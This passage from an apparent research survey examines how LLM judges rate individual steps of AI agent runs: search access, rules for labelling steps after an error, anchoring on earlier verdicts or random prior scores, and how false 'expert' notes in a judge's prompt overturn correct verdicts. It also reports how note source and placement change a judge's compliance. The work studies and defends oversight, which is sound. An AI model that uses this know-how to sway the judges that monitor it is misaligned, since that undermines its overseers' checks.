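Of the eight models that took both forms of the test, four did better with search and four did worse. GPT-5.5 gained 12.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B lost 13.3 and usually opened only the one screenshot that the prompt required. GPT-5.4 mini's balanced score rose by only 2.7 points, even though the model became much stricter with both successes and failures.

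Lù and colleagues point out that the comparison changes the whole harness, so it does not isolate the choice of screenshots. The selection of hard items also affects the comparison, but it cannot explain why the two models differ. Three other models had judged every item using search, and the items they often got wrong went into the hard set. This puts search at a disadvantage there and at an advantage in the easier set. Yet Qwen did better with the fixed input on both sets (96.0% against 93.6% on the easier one), and GPT-5.5 did better with search on both.

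How the tools work may matter as much as whether the judge has them. With the same prompt and runs, Qwen scored 71.6% in the Codex harness, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands.

A judge that searches the run may never open the step that matters. GPT-5.5 looked at about 12 screenshots in runs that typically had 121. The action log covers the other steps but is a poor substitute for screenshots. In a separate test, a judge given only the instruction and the log had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. With only the instruction and the last screenshot, it scored 49.1%, no better than guessing, although the last screenshot was enough for most of CRATE's phone runs. The paired failures probably explain this contrast, because they end with a finished product, as the successes do.

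A judge looking for proof that the task is complete may also miss an action nobody asked for. In one recording, the agent completes the project work but posts the update to the wrong Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 used search and passed this run, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Repeating the search for every action would also be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.40 per run, so separate searches for 121 steps would cost about $49 at that rate. The best judge in OSWorld-Pro labelled every step of a run for about $0.82, but those runs were about half as long.

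### The same action under different cuts

In the ALFWorld experiments, Liu and colleagues cut the same run at several points after an action and compared the ratings of that action. No published study appears to have varied the history before the action in this way, or to have rated the same action from a window, a summary and a search of the run.

The closest results are averages, which don't show how many individual ratings changed. PRInTS reports the agent's accuracy for each kind of history. In *StepShield* (2026), a judge looking for rogue actions scored 0.52 for timely detection with the current step alone, 0.59 with a five-step lookback and 0.55 with the full history.

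OSWorld-Pro's human labels would suit such a study. The same judge could label each step three times, given the last five steps, notes on the run, or the whole run. A developer could then count how many labels changed and check whether the changes brought them closer to the annotators' labels. The completion labels would be a demanding test. Under OSWorld-Pro's rules, if the agent restarts a subgoal, only the completion in the final attempt counts, so the correct label for step 10 may depend on what happens at step 40.

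## Steps that follow an earlier error or success

An agent may make a mistake, build on it for a few steps and then correct it. Whether the steps after the mistake deserve lower ratings depends on the labelling rule, and researchers use at least three. Without first choosing a rule, a researcher can't tell whether a judge that rates these steps low has recognised an inherited error or is anchoring on a mistake that no longer matters.

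### Three labelling rules

The rules come mostly from work on mathematics, where researchers train process reward models to score each step of a written solution.

Under the permanent rule, a run that contains an error stays wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, attach the label to the prefix instead of the single step. If y is 1 for a prefix that contains an error and 0 for one that doesn't, then

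y(steps 1 to t + 1) ≥ y(steps 1 to t)

The label can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The reason given is that later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives much the same reason for marking only the first error.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, express this rule as a probability model. Let h(t) be the probability that step t goes wrong, given that every step before it was right. The probability that the run is still right after step t is

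S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With invented values of 0.05 for step 1 and 0.90 for step 2, S falls to 0.095, and no later step can raise it. This follows from defining a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. That definition fits agents less well, because they can often recover from a mistake.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a new, sound approach.

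Under the local rule, a step counts as correct if it makes sense given what immediately precedes it, even if that contains a mistake. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, combines this rule with the dependence rule. If a model wrongly reports a dog bark, a later step that only restates the reasoning so far counts as correct, but one that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as wrong.

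### One run under all three rules

In this invented run, an agent has to refund a customer's most recent order. The last column gives the ratings of a hypothetical judge.

| Step | Action | Permanent | Dependence | Local | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the orders: A from 3 March, B from 9 March | right | right | right | 0.9 |
| 2 | Select order A as the most recent | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.1 |
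| 3 | Open order A to check that it qualifies for a refund | wrong | wrong | right | 0.2 |
| 4 | Notice that B is later and open order B | wrong | right | right | 0.3 |
| 5 | Refund order B | wrong | right | right | 0.3 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge's ratings match all five labels under the permanent rule, three under the dependence rule and two under the local rule. The low ratings for steps 4 and 5 are correct under the permanent rule but look like anchoring under the other two. A judge that gave both steps 0.9 would match every label under the dependence rule but miss two errors under the permanent rule.

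For training agents, the dependence rule seems the most sensible of the three. The permanent rule penalises step 4, which corrected the error, and the local rule gives credit for checking the wrong order. But the dependence rule is also the hardest for the judge to apply, because the judge has to decide whether a repair is complete. If the agent had refunded order A at step 3, opening order B would not have reversed the refund.

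Jia and colleagues suggest another way to handle repairs, as a possible extension of their method. They would remove whatever the solution has retracted and score what remains. In the refund run, that would leave steps 1, 4 and 5, none of which is an error.

There is some evidence that existing process reward models undervalue work that corrects an earlier error. Yang and colleagues tested three of these models on maths solutions that all reached the correct answer, some without any errors and others after correcting one.

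| Process reward model | Error-free solutions accepted | Repaired solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

These are verdicts on whole solutions by specially trained models, so they are weak evidence of how a general language model rates an agent's step. The two sets were also not matched. Solutions with a repair are probably longer and answer harder problems, and either difference could lower acceptance.

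### AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench* (March 2026) applies the dependence rule to agents. Its 1,000 runs, with 8,509 labelled steps, come from five models that each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks cover answering questions using several documents, web research, calling tools and customer service.

Human experts labeled each step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After an error, they also gave −1 to every step that depended on it, until the agent explicitly corrected the mistake or moved to a subtask that did not depend on it. A step in which the agent noticed an earlier error and acted on it got +1, so the refund run would get +1, −1, −1, +1, +1.

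The judge's prompt includes the same rule under the name "cumulative penalty". A judge that lowers its labels after an error is therefore following instructions. The lower labels would count as anchoring only if they continued after the penalty should have ended.

The prompt is less clear about hindsight. The judge sees the whole run but must rate each step on the information available at that point. However, a false statement may get 0 instead of −1 if no later step relies on it, and the judge can check that only by reading the later steps.

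The experts reached their 89.1% agreement after seeing suggested labels from three language models. To check whether the suggestions had anchored the experts, the team had a separate group relabel 100 runs without suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. The team concludes that the suggestions made labelling easier without introducing much bias, but 84.1% is probably the fairer standard for a judge that works without suggestions.

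The team tested 20 judges. For six of them, the table shows the percentage of steps each labelled correctly and the percentage of runs in which it found the first error or correctly reported none.

| Judge | Step labels | First error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
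| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3 | 37.5 |

The best judge comes close to the human figure of 84.1%. The published label shares imply that about 63% of steps are labeled +1, so a judge that approved every step would score higher than many of the smaller models.

On the longest quarter of runs, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22 points. As with the failure logs, length may not be the cause of these drops.

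### Accuracy after the first error

*AgentProcessBench* does not report accuracy separately for steps after the first error, and the overall figure can hide anchoring. Suppose a ten-step run goes wrong at step 3 and never recovers. A judge that spots the error and then labels every later step −1 gets every label right without examining those steps. If the agent had fully repaired the error at step 6, the same judge would get steps 6 through 10 wrong.

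A judge can also make the opposite mistake. If it misses the error at step 3, it may approve every step that depends on that error and get eight labels wrong because of one oversight. First-error accuracy counts this as a single miss, but it doesn't score the steps after the first error, so it can't detect anchoring either.

The best proprietary judge and the best open one both gave +1 too often, including to wrong steps. This is evidence against a general tendency to penalize runs with errors, but a judge can be lenient overall and still be too harsh after a repair.

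The labels are public, so it would be easy to compute accuracy on repaired steps alone. Suitable runs probably exist, since 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs are wrong, depending on the task source. The agent must have corrected these errors or succeeded despite them.

The team tested whether applying the penalty makes the labels more useful. A judge assessed eight runs of each task from GAIA, a set of web-research tasks. A program kept the runs the judge considered successful and used the step labels to choose among them. The table shows how often the chosen run was correct.

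| Judge | Errors carried forward | Each step judged independently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |

The team infers that carrying errors forward helps if the judge can reliably follow their consequences. That makes sense, because carrying an unrepaired early error forward lowers the score of every step built on it. But the percentages are all consistent with a set of 53 tasks, in which case the first judge made two more correct choices, the second seven fewer and the third three fewer. The experiment measured how well each judge chose a run, so it does not show which version produces better ratings of single steps.

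Under this rule, the share of correct steps can make a persistent agent look worse than one that quits, because an agent that keeps trying after a mistake collects more −1 labels. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks.

### Ratings can fall without an earlier error

Some judges rate late steps lower whether or not an error came earlier, so comparing the ratings before and after an error would not by itself measure anchoring. In *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded 594,690 steps of maths solutions from PRM800K, a dataset with expert labels. The experts accepted 91.3% of the steps and GPT-5-mini accepted 83.1%. It was stricter relative to the experts towards the end of a solution, with a correlation of −0.22 between a step's position and its grade from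 GPT-5-mini minus its grade from the expert.

Earlier errors are unlikely to explain this trend. PRM800K's labellers generally stopped at the first mistake, so the late steps in the data mostly follow sound work. Part of the trend may come from the kinds of step that occur late. GPT-5-mini under-rated computation and verification by almost 15 percentage points each, and verification naturally comes near the end.

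An agent's errors also come before the steps they might affect. In the refund run, a judge with this habit would rate step 5 below step 1 even if the agent had chosen order B immediately. A test for anchoring must therefore compare steps of the same kind at the same position.

### Does success colour the ratings?

A judge may also rate a step higher because the run succeeded. Fan and colleagues looked for this effect in JEV's ratings from the first 25 rounds of one ALFWorld training run. The last line of each log gave the outcome. The kind of step, such as going somewhere new or looking around, explained 39% of the variance in the ratings, while the outcome of the run explained 7%.

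This rules out the simplest form of the problem, in which JEV rates every step in a successful run high and every step in a failed run low. It does not show that the outcome has little influence. If a share p of the steps belongs to successful runs, an outcome that explains 7% of the variance corresponds to a difference in average rating of

√(0.07 / (p(1 − p))) standard deviations

For p = 0.5 this is a substantial difference of 0.53 standard deviations, and averaging the ratings over a run makes it much clearer. If ratings varied independently, the average of 30 steps would have a standard deviation only 0.18 times that of a single rating, so the same difference would be almost three standard deviations. This may be why Fan and colleagues also found that a failed run almost never had a higher average rating than the median successful run.

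Some of this difference is surely justified, because successful runs contain more useful actions. For the same reason, the 39% and the 7% partly overlap, and neither measures a separate cause. The question given to JEV also inflates the share attributed to the kind of step, because it lists going to a new place as progress, and repeats and actions with no effect as failures to make progress.

Actions without effect got the same low ratings in successful and failed runs, averaging 0.06. But these actions are easy to judge, because the question included an explicit instruction to reject them. A run's outcome is more likely to affect the rating when the value of an action is unclear, as when an agent returns to a place it has already searched. Fan and colleagues do not compare such actions between successful and failed runs, but in Liu and colleagues' mug run, JEV rated the premature placement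 higher when the history included the successful ending.

On WebShop, the outcome influences the ratings by design, because the question given to JEV includes the premise that if the purchase matched the request, the agent opened the right product and selected the right options. In one pair of runs on the same task, opening the product and buying it scored above 0.9 in the successful run and below 0.1 in the failed one. This gap is reasonable when the products differ. The 39% and 7% figures apply only to ALFWorld, and the proportions on WebShop may differ.

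A more direct test would keep the rest of the log the same and replace the final statement of success with one of failure, or remove it. This would work best on runs whose outcome is unclear from the rest of the log, because otherwise the judge could ignore a false final statement.

Labels that researchers derive from outcomes have a related problem. A common method continues a solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often the continuations succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that this method credits a faulty step if the model later corrects it. In the refund run, selecting order A would look sound whenever the agent later noticed order B. The paper proposes having a language model check whether a later step revised the original step, and counting that continuation as a failure for the revised step.

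Earlier success may also influence a judge, but there is less evidence for this. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) studied verdicts on whole runs, including runs in which the user changed the request partway through. Weak judges often gave priority to how well the agent had carried out the original plan. Judges also tended to reward an agent for retrying after an error, even if it repeated the exact call that had failed. Such a judge could treat any retry as a repair and stop penalising the error too soon.

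### The matched-history test

A researcher could isolate anchoring by having the judge rate the same action from the same state after two histories, one without errors and one with an error that was fully repaired. A third history, with a harmless detour, would separate the effect of the error from that of the extra steps.

| Step | Clean history | Harmless detour | Repaired error |
|---|---|---|---|
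| 1 | List the orders | List the orders | List the orders |
| 2 | Select B and open it | Open the contact details | Select A as the most recent |
| 3 | **Refund B** | Open the loyalty account | Open A |
| 4 | | Select B and open it | Notice that B is later and open it |
| 5 | | **Refund B** | **Refund B** |

Suppose the judge rates the refund 0.90 after the clean history, 0.86 after the detour and 0.71 after the repaired error. The extra steps then lower the rating by 0.04, and the error lowers it by a further 0.15. The refund is step 5 in both longer histories, so the 0.15 drop would not be affected if the judge tended to rate later steps lower.

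The repair has to be complete, because if the agent had already refunded order A, sent the customer a wrong message or used up a limited number of actions, the states would differ and a lower rating might be justified. The judge also needs to see both order dates. Without them, a lower rating could be reasonable, since an agent that misread one date may have misread another.

The judge must rate whether the action advances the task from the current state. If it instead rated whether the run so far contains an error, the permanent rule would apply, and a lower rating after an earlier error would be correct.

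Two further versions would show whether a judge approves everything. In one, the agent never notices its mistake and refunds order A. In the other, it claims to have rechecked the dates and then refunds order A anyway. The judge should rate both refunds low.

Each rating also needs a separate request, because a judge that labels a whole run in one answer, as in *AgentProcessBench*, can see its earlier verdicts. If it gave step 2 a −1, that verdict could by itself lower its rating of step 5. The judge in *Counsel* rates each step separately and sees neither later steps nor its previous verdicts, which is the right set-up here.

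The number of pairs needed depends on how much the difference in ratings varies from pair to pair. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, about 125 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of 0.05 at the 5% significance level.

No published study appears to have run this test on a step judge. The closest design is in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), which examined how agents behave after wasted effort. The researchers inserted up to ten dead-end steps into an agent's history, as tool calls with realistic results. They compared the ten-step version with an empty history and with a neutral history of the same shape and length. The neutral history helps separate the effect of the dead ends from that of a longer prompt. However, the experiment measured the agent's choices, not ratings of them.

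Other studies supply parts of the design. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's responses in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages, to see how much the outcome depends on that response. *trajectory-judge* pairs faulty agent runs with the clean runs they came from, but does not repair the faults.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) raises the same concern about models that solve problems with an incorrect draft in the prompt. A model might recognise that the draft is wrong and still repeat its errors. If judges behave similarly, telling them that the agent has corrected its mistake might not remove the anchoring.

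ALFWorld would be a good place to start, because its simulator can confirm that two states are the same. The mug run already contains a suitable case. Given the prefix, JEV rated going to the microwave at step 8 only 0.23. In steps 6 and 7, the agent put the mug down too early and picked it up again, so deleting those steps would still leave the agent in front of the cabinet with the cold mug in its hand. If JEV still rated going to the microwave at about 0.23, the earlier mistake would not explain the low rating, which would more likely come from JEV's preference for actions that match the wording of the task.

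## Earlier verdicts and scores left in the judge's prompt

When a judge rates a run step by step in one conversation, its earlier ratings stay in the prompt. The prompt can also include verdicts from elsewhere, such as a score from an earlier round of review or a note from a cheaper judge that screened the run first. Four experiments measured how much such verdicts change the next one, but none tested ratings of single agent actions. Three used short texts, and the fourth used verdicts on whole runs.

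### After a series of yes or no answers

A 2026 experiment used 84,088 calls to ask 12 models whether pieces of code were ready for production, user comments were appropriate or meals were healthy. Each model judged each of the 63 short items ten times in a fresh prompt and ten times after each kind of history. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with their answers, which were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly mixed.

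The bias score compares two shares of answers:

B = P(r | history) − P(r | fresh prompt)

where r is the answer that dominates the history. By this definition, a positive score means that the judge moved toward the earlier answers. The average was −0.054, or about five percentage points away from them. Yet the experiment's stated conclusion is that models shift toward the prevailing answer.

| History | Average score | Shift according to the definition |
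|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | −0.113 | 11.3 points toward yes |
| Mostly yes | +0.053 | 5.3 points toward yes |
| Evenly mixed | −0.101 | Unclear, since no answer dominates |

The conclusion would be right if the score measured the change in the share of yes answers, but the score can't be doing that for two small models judging code. In a fresh prompt, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" a probability of 0.13 and 0.14, so the share of yes answers could fall by only about 14 points. Yet their average score after mostly-no histories was between −0.32 and −0.39. Their measured probability of "yes" rose after both kinds of history, so a long series of noes made these models say yes more often when judging code. The direction is uncertain for the other ten models.

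The size of the effect is less doubtful. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons between a prompt with history and a fresh prompt. Ignoring direction, mostly-no histories moved the share of yes answers by 16.9 points on average, about 1.5 times the 11.1 points for mostly-yes histories. Chance accounts for part of both averages because each share is based on only ten answers. If a judge says yes to an item half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by about 18 points on average even without any history, although the judge's answers to most items were far more consistent.

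The shift was largest on items where the model was uncertain. The average score was −0.135 where a model's ten fresh answers were most divided, and −0.041 where all ten agreed. The overall average was 0.17 standard deviations below zero. Because this effect is small, the roughly 7% of answers with no clear yes or no matter. Depending on how they are counted, the effect ranges from 0.025 to 0.32 standard deviations below zero.

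On average, 50 earlier answers had no more effect than 5. But in a closer test on code, Llama's probability of "yes" rose by a further 0.13 when the mostly-yes history grew from 5 to 50 turns.

The experiment also found no effect of position, though this test can't rule out a recency effect. Five noes at the start of a 50-turn history, at its end or spread throughout gave scores of −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. The other 45 turns contained evenly mixed verdicts, and 50 turns of mixed verdicts alone gave −0.30 for Nano and −0.45 for Llama, so the five noes may have added nothing in any position. Fifty factual questions, such as the capital of France, gave only −0.05 and −0.18. Most of the shift came from the verdicts in the prompt rather than the prompt's length.

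### Does interleaving help?

In a further test, the history was the model's own answers, as it would be for a step judge. Three models each judged 21 items in one conversation, ordered from clearly good to doubtful to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14.

A perfect judge would show much the same rise, because the clearly bad items, for which "no" is the right answer, begin at position 14. The rise therefore doesn't show that the judge becomes stricter as it goes along. Compared with fresh prompts, the average shift in this order was −0.015, which is not statistically significant.

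When good and bad items alternated, the share of "no" stopped rising, as it had to once the bad items no longer came last. But the shift from the fresh answers was larger, at −0.116. This test therefore does not support the recommendation, made from the experiment, to balance the items when fresh prompts are too expensive.

### Past decisions and the facts behind them

A history of verdicts contains both the earlier items and the decisions on them. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. The model had to approve or deny a request, such as a refund, under a written policy, with three past cases in the prompt. The main test used 65 borderline requests, each of which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when the prompt contained no past cases.

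One customer requested a refund for a game after an update removed its online co-op mode. The customer had played for three hours, past the two-hour limit for a guaranteed refund, so approval was discretionary. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six attempts when three similar cases in the prompt were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved.

Across the 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 41.7 points. When the prompt gave the facts of past cases without the decisions, cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 26.2 points compared with cases that deserved denial. Yao and colleagues suggest that a request looks weaker next to strong ones. The drop was about as large for requests that human annotators would approve as for those they would deny, so it was not a correction toward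 the right answer.

These past cases were near-copies of the request being judged. When they were instead near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their decisions moved approval by 9 points rather than 43, while changing their facts still moved it by 22 points in the opposite direction. If the two effects add up, near-copies of the request being judged that deserved and received approval raise the approval rate by about 15 points compared with those that deserved and received denial. Near-copies of a different request lower it by about 13 points in the same comparison.

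Comparison with earlier items may help explain why mostly-no histories moved answers toward yes in the 12-model experiment, where the histories contained different items with correct verdicts. After several pieces of bad code, the next piece may look better, and the recorded noes may be too weak to offset this. Comparison would not explain why mostly-yes histories also moved answers toward yes.

### A prior score for the same text

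An earlier score for the very text being judged is a more direct influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested this with eight judges and 20 texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges scored every text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The text stayed the same in three conditions:

| Condition | What the prompt adds to the task, text and scoring guide |
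|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing |
| C1 | A statement that the text is a revision |
| C2 | The revision statement, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score |

The prior score was a random number from 0 to just below 4, so it carried no information about the text. The prompt left this out, so a judge could reasonably have treated the score as a real earlier evaluation.

| Judge | Change in score, C0 to C2 | Change in share accepted (points) |
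|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge but the last. All the judges are older models, and size alone did not prevent the drop, since the two with the largest drops were both strong commercial models. The average drop was 0.28 to 0.34 for creative writing, factual questions and summaries, but only 0.05 for code review. The code review result is mildly encouraging for ratings of coding agents, though it is based on only five texts.

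Comparing C1 with C2 does not isolate the effect of the prior score, because C2 also adds the attempt number and changes the layout. A judge might be stricter with a fourth attempt whatever the earlier score was. Varying the prior score within C2 isolates its effect better, because the rest of the prompt stays the same.

The researchers made this comparison for a few texts and concluded that the presence of the added details matters more than the score's value. Their clearest case was a piece of creative writing judged by GPT-4.1. The probability that its score began with 4 instead of 5 rose from 7% in C0 to 100% in C2, and stayed at 100% for prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9. However, this measure would miss a change between 4.1 and 4.8, because both begin with 4.

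Another of their results points the other way. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.267 for each point added to the prior score. This is close to what one would expect if the judge averaged its own opinion with the prior score:

y = (1 − w)·y₀ + w·a

Here y₀ is the score without the added details, a the prior score and w its weight. The average score was 4.245 in C0 and 3.817 in C2, and the prior scores averaged 2.475. This gives

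w = (4.245 − 3.817) / (4.245 − 2.475) ≈ 0.24

so the formula predicts a rise of 0.24 per point, against the observed 0.267. On this summary, GPT-4.1 behaved as if the prior score made up about a quarter of its rating.

### Warnings work better than more reasoning

The same summary was used to test two added instructions. One told the judge to analyse each criterion before scoring, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details. With the first instruction, the drop from C0 to C2 grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. With the second, the value of the prior score no longer made any difference, but the drop was still 0.46 points. Apparently, even when the number itself had no effect, the judge could still give a lower rating to a text presented as a revision with a low score.

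The warning worked better on real data from a system that checks marketing messages for compliance. Each message could receive one of three labels, and human labels were the standard. The researchers took 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, inserted a wrong label as the prior verdict, and had GPT-4.1 judge them again.

| Added instruction | Accuracy without a prior label | Accuracy with a wrong prior label |
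|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The estimate of the warning's effect has a margin of error of about five points in either direction, so a small loss is still possible. The warning was also less effective on the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these without the old label and 11.3% with it. Those figures rose to 29.7% and 22.5% when the warning was added. A warning is worth adding if the old label has to stay in the prompt, but removing the label is safer.

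### A false note to a judge that can check

The judges in those experiments could only read, but a judge with tools can test a claim, which might protect it from a false verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using judges that could read an agent's whole trajectory, run code, query databases and inspect files. The prompt included a false note that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached a verdict.

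In one run, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note about the outcome, the judge checked the database and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With a note that the agent had failed, the judge ran much the same checks and again found all 200 records in place. It then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the run with a confidence of 0.70.

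Brown and colleagues repeated this on about 980 runs per judge, with tasks in databases, file systems, web research, terminals and software repair. They took the majority of three verdicts without a note, then the majority of three with a note that contradicted the first majority, so the note was true only when that majority was wrong. The percentages in brackets follow from the published counts.

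| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |

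False notes overturned about a quarter of the correct verdicts overall. Opus went from being the most accurate judge without notes to the least accurate with them. The share overturned also varied widely by task, from 3% for Sonnet on software repair to 77% for Qwen on databases. Some verdicts may have flipped by chance, and there was no second set of runs without a note to measure how many. Sonnet's 3% suggests that chance flips are rare, at least for that judge on software repair.

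Notes of failure overturned correct verdicts more often than notes of success did on four of the five sets of tasks. On the database tasks, the rates were 61% for notes of failure and 34% for notes of success. Software repair was the exception, with rates of 21% and 36%.

### When a judge should defer

A judge that changes its mind after an expert's note is not necessarily irrational. Suppose the judge is right with probability p, the reviewer is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, the odds that the reviewer is right are

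r(1 − p) : p(1 − r)

These odds favour the reviewer whenever r is larger than p. A judge that is right 75% of the time should therefore follow any reviewer who is right more often than that, as an expert who writes a confident review might well be. In the database run, however, the judge had seen all the records and was 99% confident without the note, so it should defer only to a reviewer who is right more than 99% of the time.

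Many of the flips resembled the database run. Brown and colleagues had three models, one of them Opus itself, compare the judge's behaviour with and without the note on a subset of runs. In 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge investigated about as well as it had without the note and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it. The smaller judges more often stopped checking too early or invented a reason to agree with the note. Flips were slightly more common when the Claude judges took more turns to investigate, but harder runs probably need more turns, so the extra checking may not have caused the flips.

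The most effective remedy Brown and colleagues tested was a one-line instruction to treat any earlier review as possibly unreliable and reach an independent conclusion. For Sonnet, it cut harmful flips, where a right verdict becomes wrong, from 18% to 5%, but it also cut corrections of wrong verdicts from 30% to 12%. Suppose the judge would be right 75% of the time on its own and the earlier review always contradicts the verdict it would have given. Without the instruction, the judge loses 0.75 × 18 = 13.5 percentage points of accuracy and gains 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, a net loss of 6. With the instruction, the net loss is less than one point. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement only reduced harmful flips from 18% to 16%.

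### Who gave the verdict and where it stands

The notes in the main test were unusually forceful. The average rate of harmful flips fell from 31% to 11% when the note came instead from someone who had only skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished.

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, with a note claiming that each run contained all of them. The score is the percentage of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet marked after seeing the note, so 100% means it accepted the whole note.

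| Variation | Errors added |
|---|---|
| Source: domain expert | 80% |
| Source: automated checker | 54% |
| Source: another language-model judge | 38% |
| Place: system prompt | 77% |
| Place: user message after the trajectory | 66% |
| Place: one assistant turn after the trajectory | 43% |
| Place: 25 assistant turns throughout the trajectory | 42% |

The system prompt holds the developer's general instructions, while assistant turns normally hold a model's own output. The last four rows use the same expert note and differ only in where it is placed. Repeating the note 25 times made no difference. The wording varied slightly between sources, so the source may not fully explain the gap between an expert and a language-model judge.

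### Rating a run in one conversation

When a step judge rates a whole run in one conversation, its earlier ratings appear in assistant turns, come from a language model and mostly concern other steps. Verdicts with these features had weaker effects in the experiments above. The earlier ratings are therefore unlikely to cause a large error in every later rating, but they could still have a large effect on the ratings of some steps.

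Repeated actions are one such case. In the date-parsing run, step 5 repeats the search from step 1 almost exactly. The judge may have rightly rated the first search highly because it located both files. Yao and colleagues found that earlier decisions on near-copies influence new decisions the most, so a high rating for step 1 would raise the rating of step 5, even though the repetition should lower it.

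A mediocre step may also look good by contrast when it follows several bad ones, even if the conversation contains no ratings. A fresh prompt with the full prefix would not fix this, because it would still include the bad steps.

An error in one rating can also carry over into later ratings. Suppose each new rating is three quarters the judge's own assessment and one quarter the average of its earlier ratings. The weight of one quarter comes from GPT-4.1's scores for a single summary, so this is only an illustration. If the judge overrates step 1 by 0.40, it then overrates step 2 by 0.10, step 3 by 0.06 and step 4 by 0.05. Over the seven steps after the first, these later errors add up to 0.33, nearly as much as the original error. All the errors are overratings, so averaging the ratings over the run does not cancel them.

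Earlier verdicts can sometimes legitimately influence a rating. If an agent chose the wrong order to refund, that mistake matters for the next step under the dependence rule. However, the log already contains the choice and the order dates, so the judge can identify the mistake again without the earlier verdict. An earlier verdict adds useful information only if the judge had evidence then that it lacks now, for example because the prompt no longer includes an old tool output.

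Yao and colleagues' design would also work well for step ratings. A researcher could keep the steps fixed and replace the judge's earlier ratings with uniformly high ones, uniformly low ones or none. Any difference in the next rating would then come from the earlier ratings alone. Changing the earlier steps instead of the ratings would measure contrast.

### What a fresh prompt per step costs

The simplest way to keep a judge from seeing its own ratings is to write a new prompt for each step that includes the task, the log and the question but none of the judge's earlier answers. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use this layout in SOAP but leave out the question.

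This can require many more tokens than reading the run once. If a run has T steps of n tokens each, fresh prompts with the prefix view contain

n(1 + 2 + … + T) = nT(T + 1)/2

tokens in total. The software-engineering runs in Zhang's survey averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,050 tokens per turn. Rating every turn this way takes about 4.3 million input tokens, 32 times the length of the run. With the hindsight view, every prompt contains the whole run, and the total is 8.4 million.

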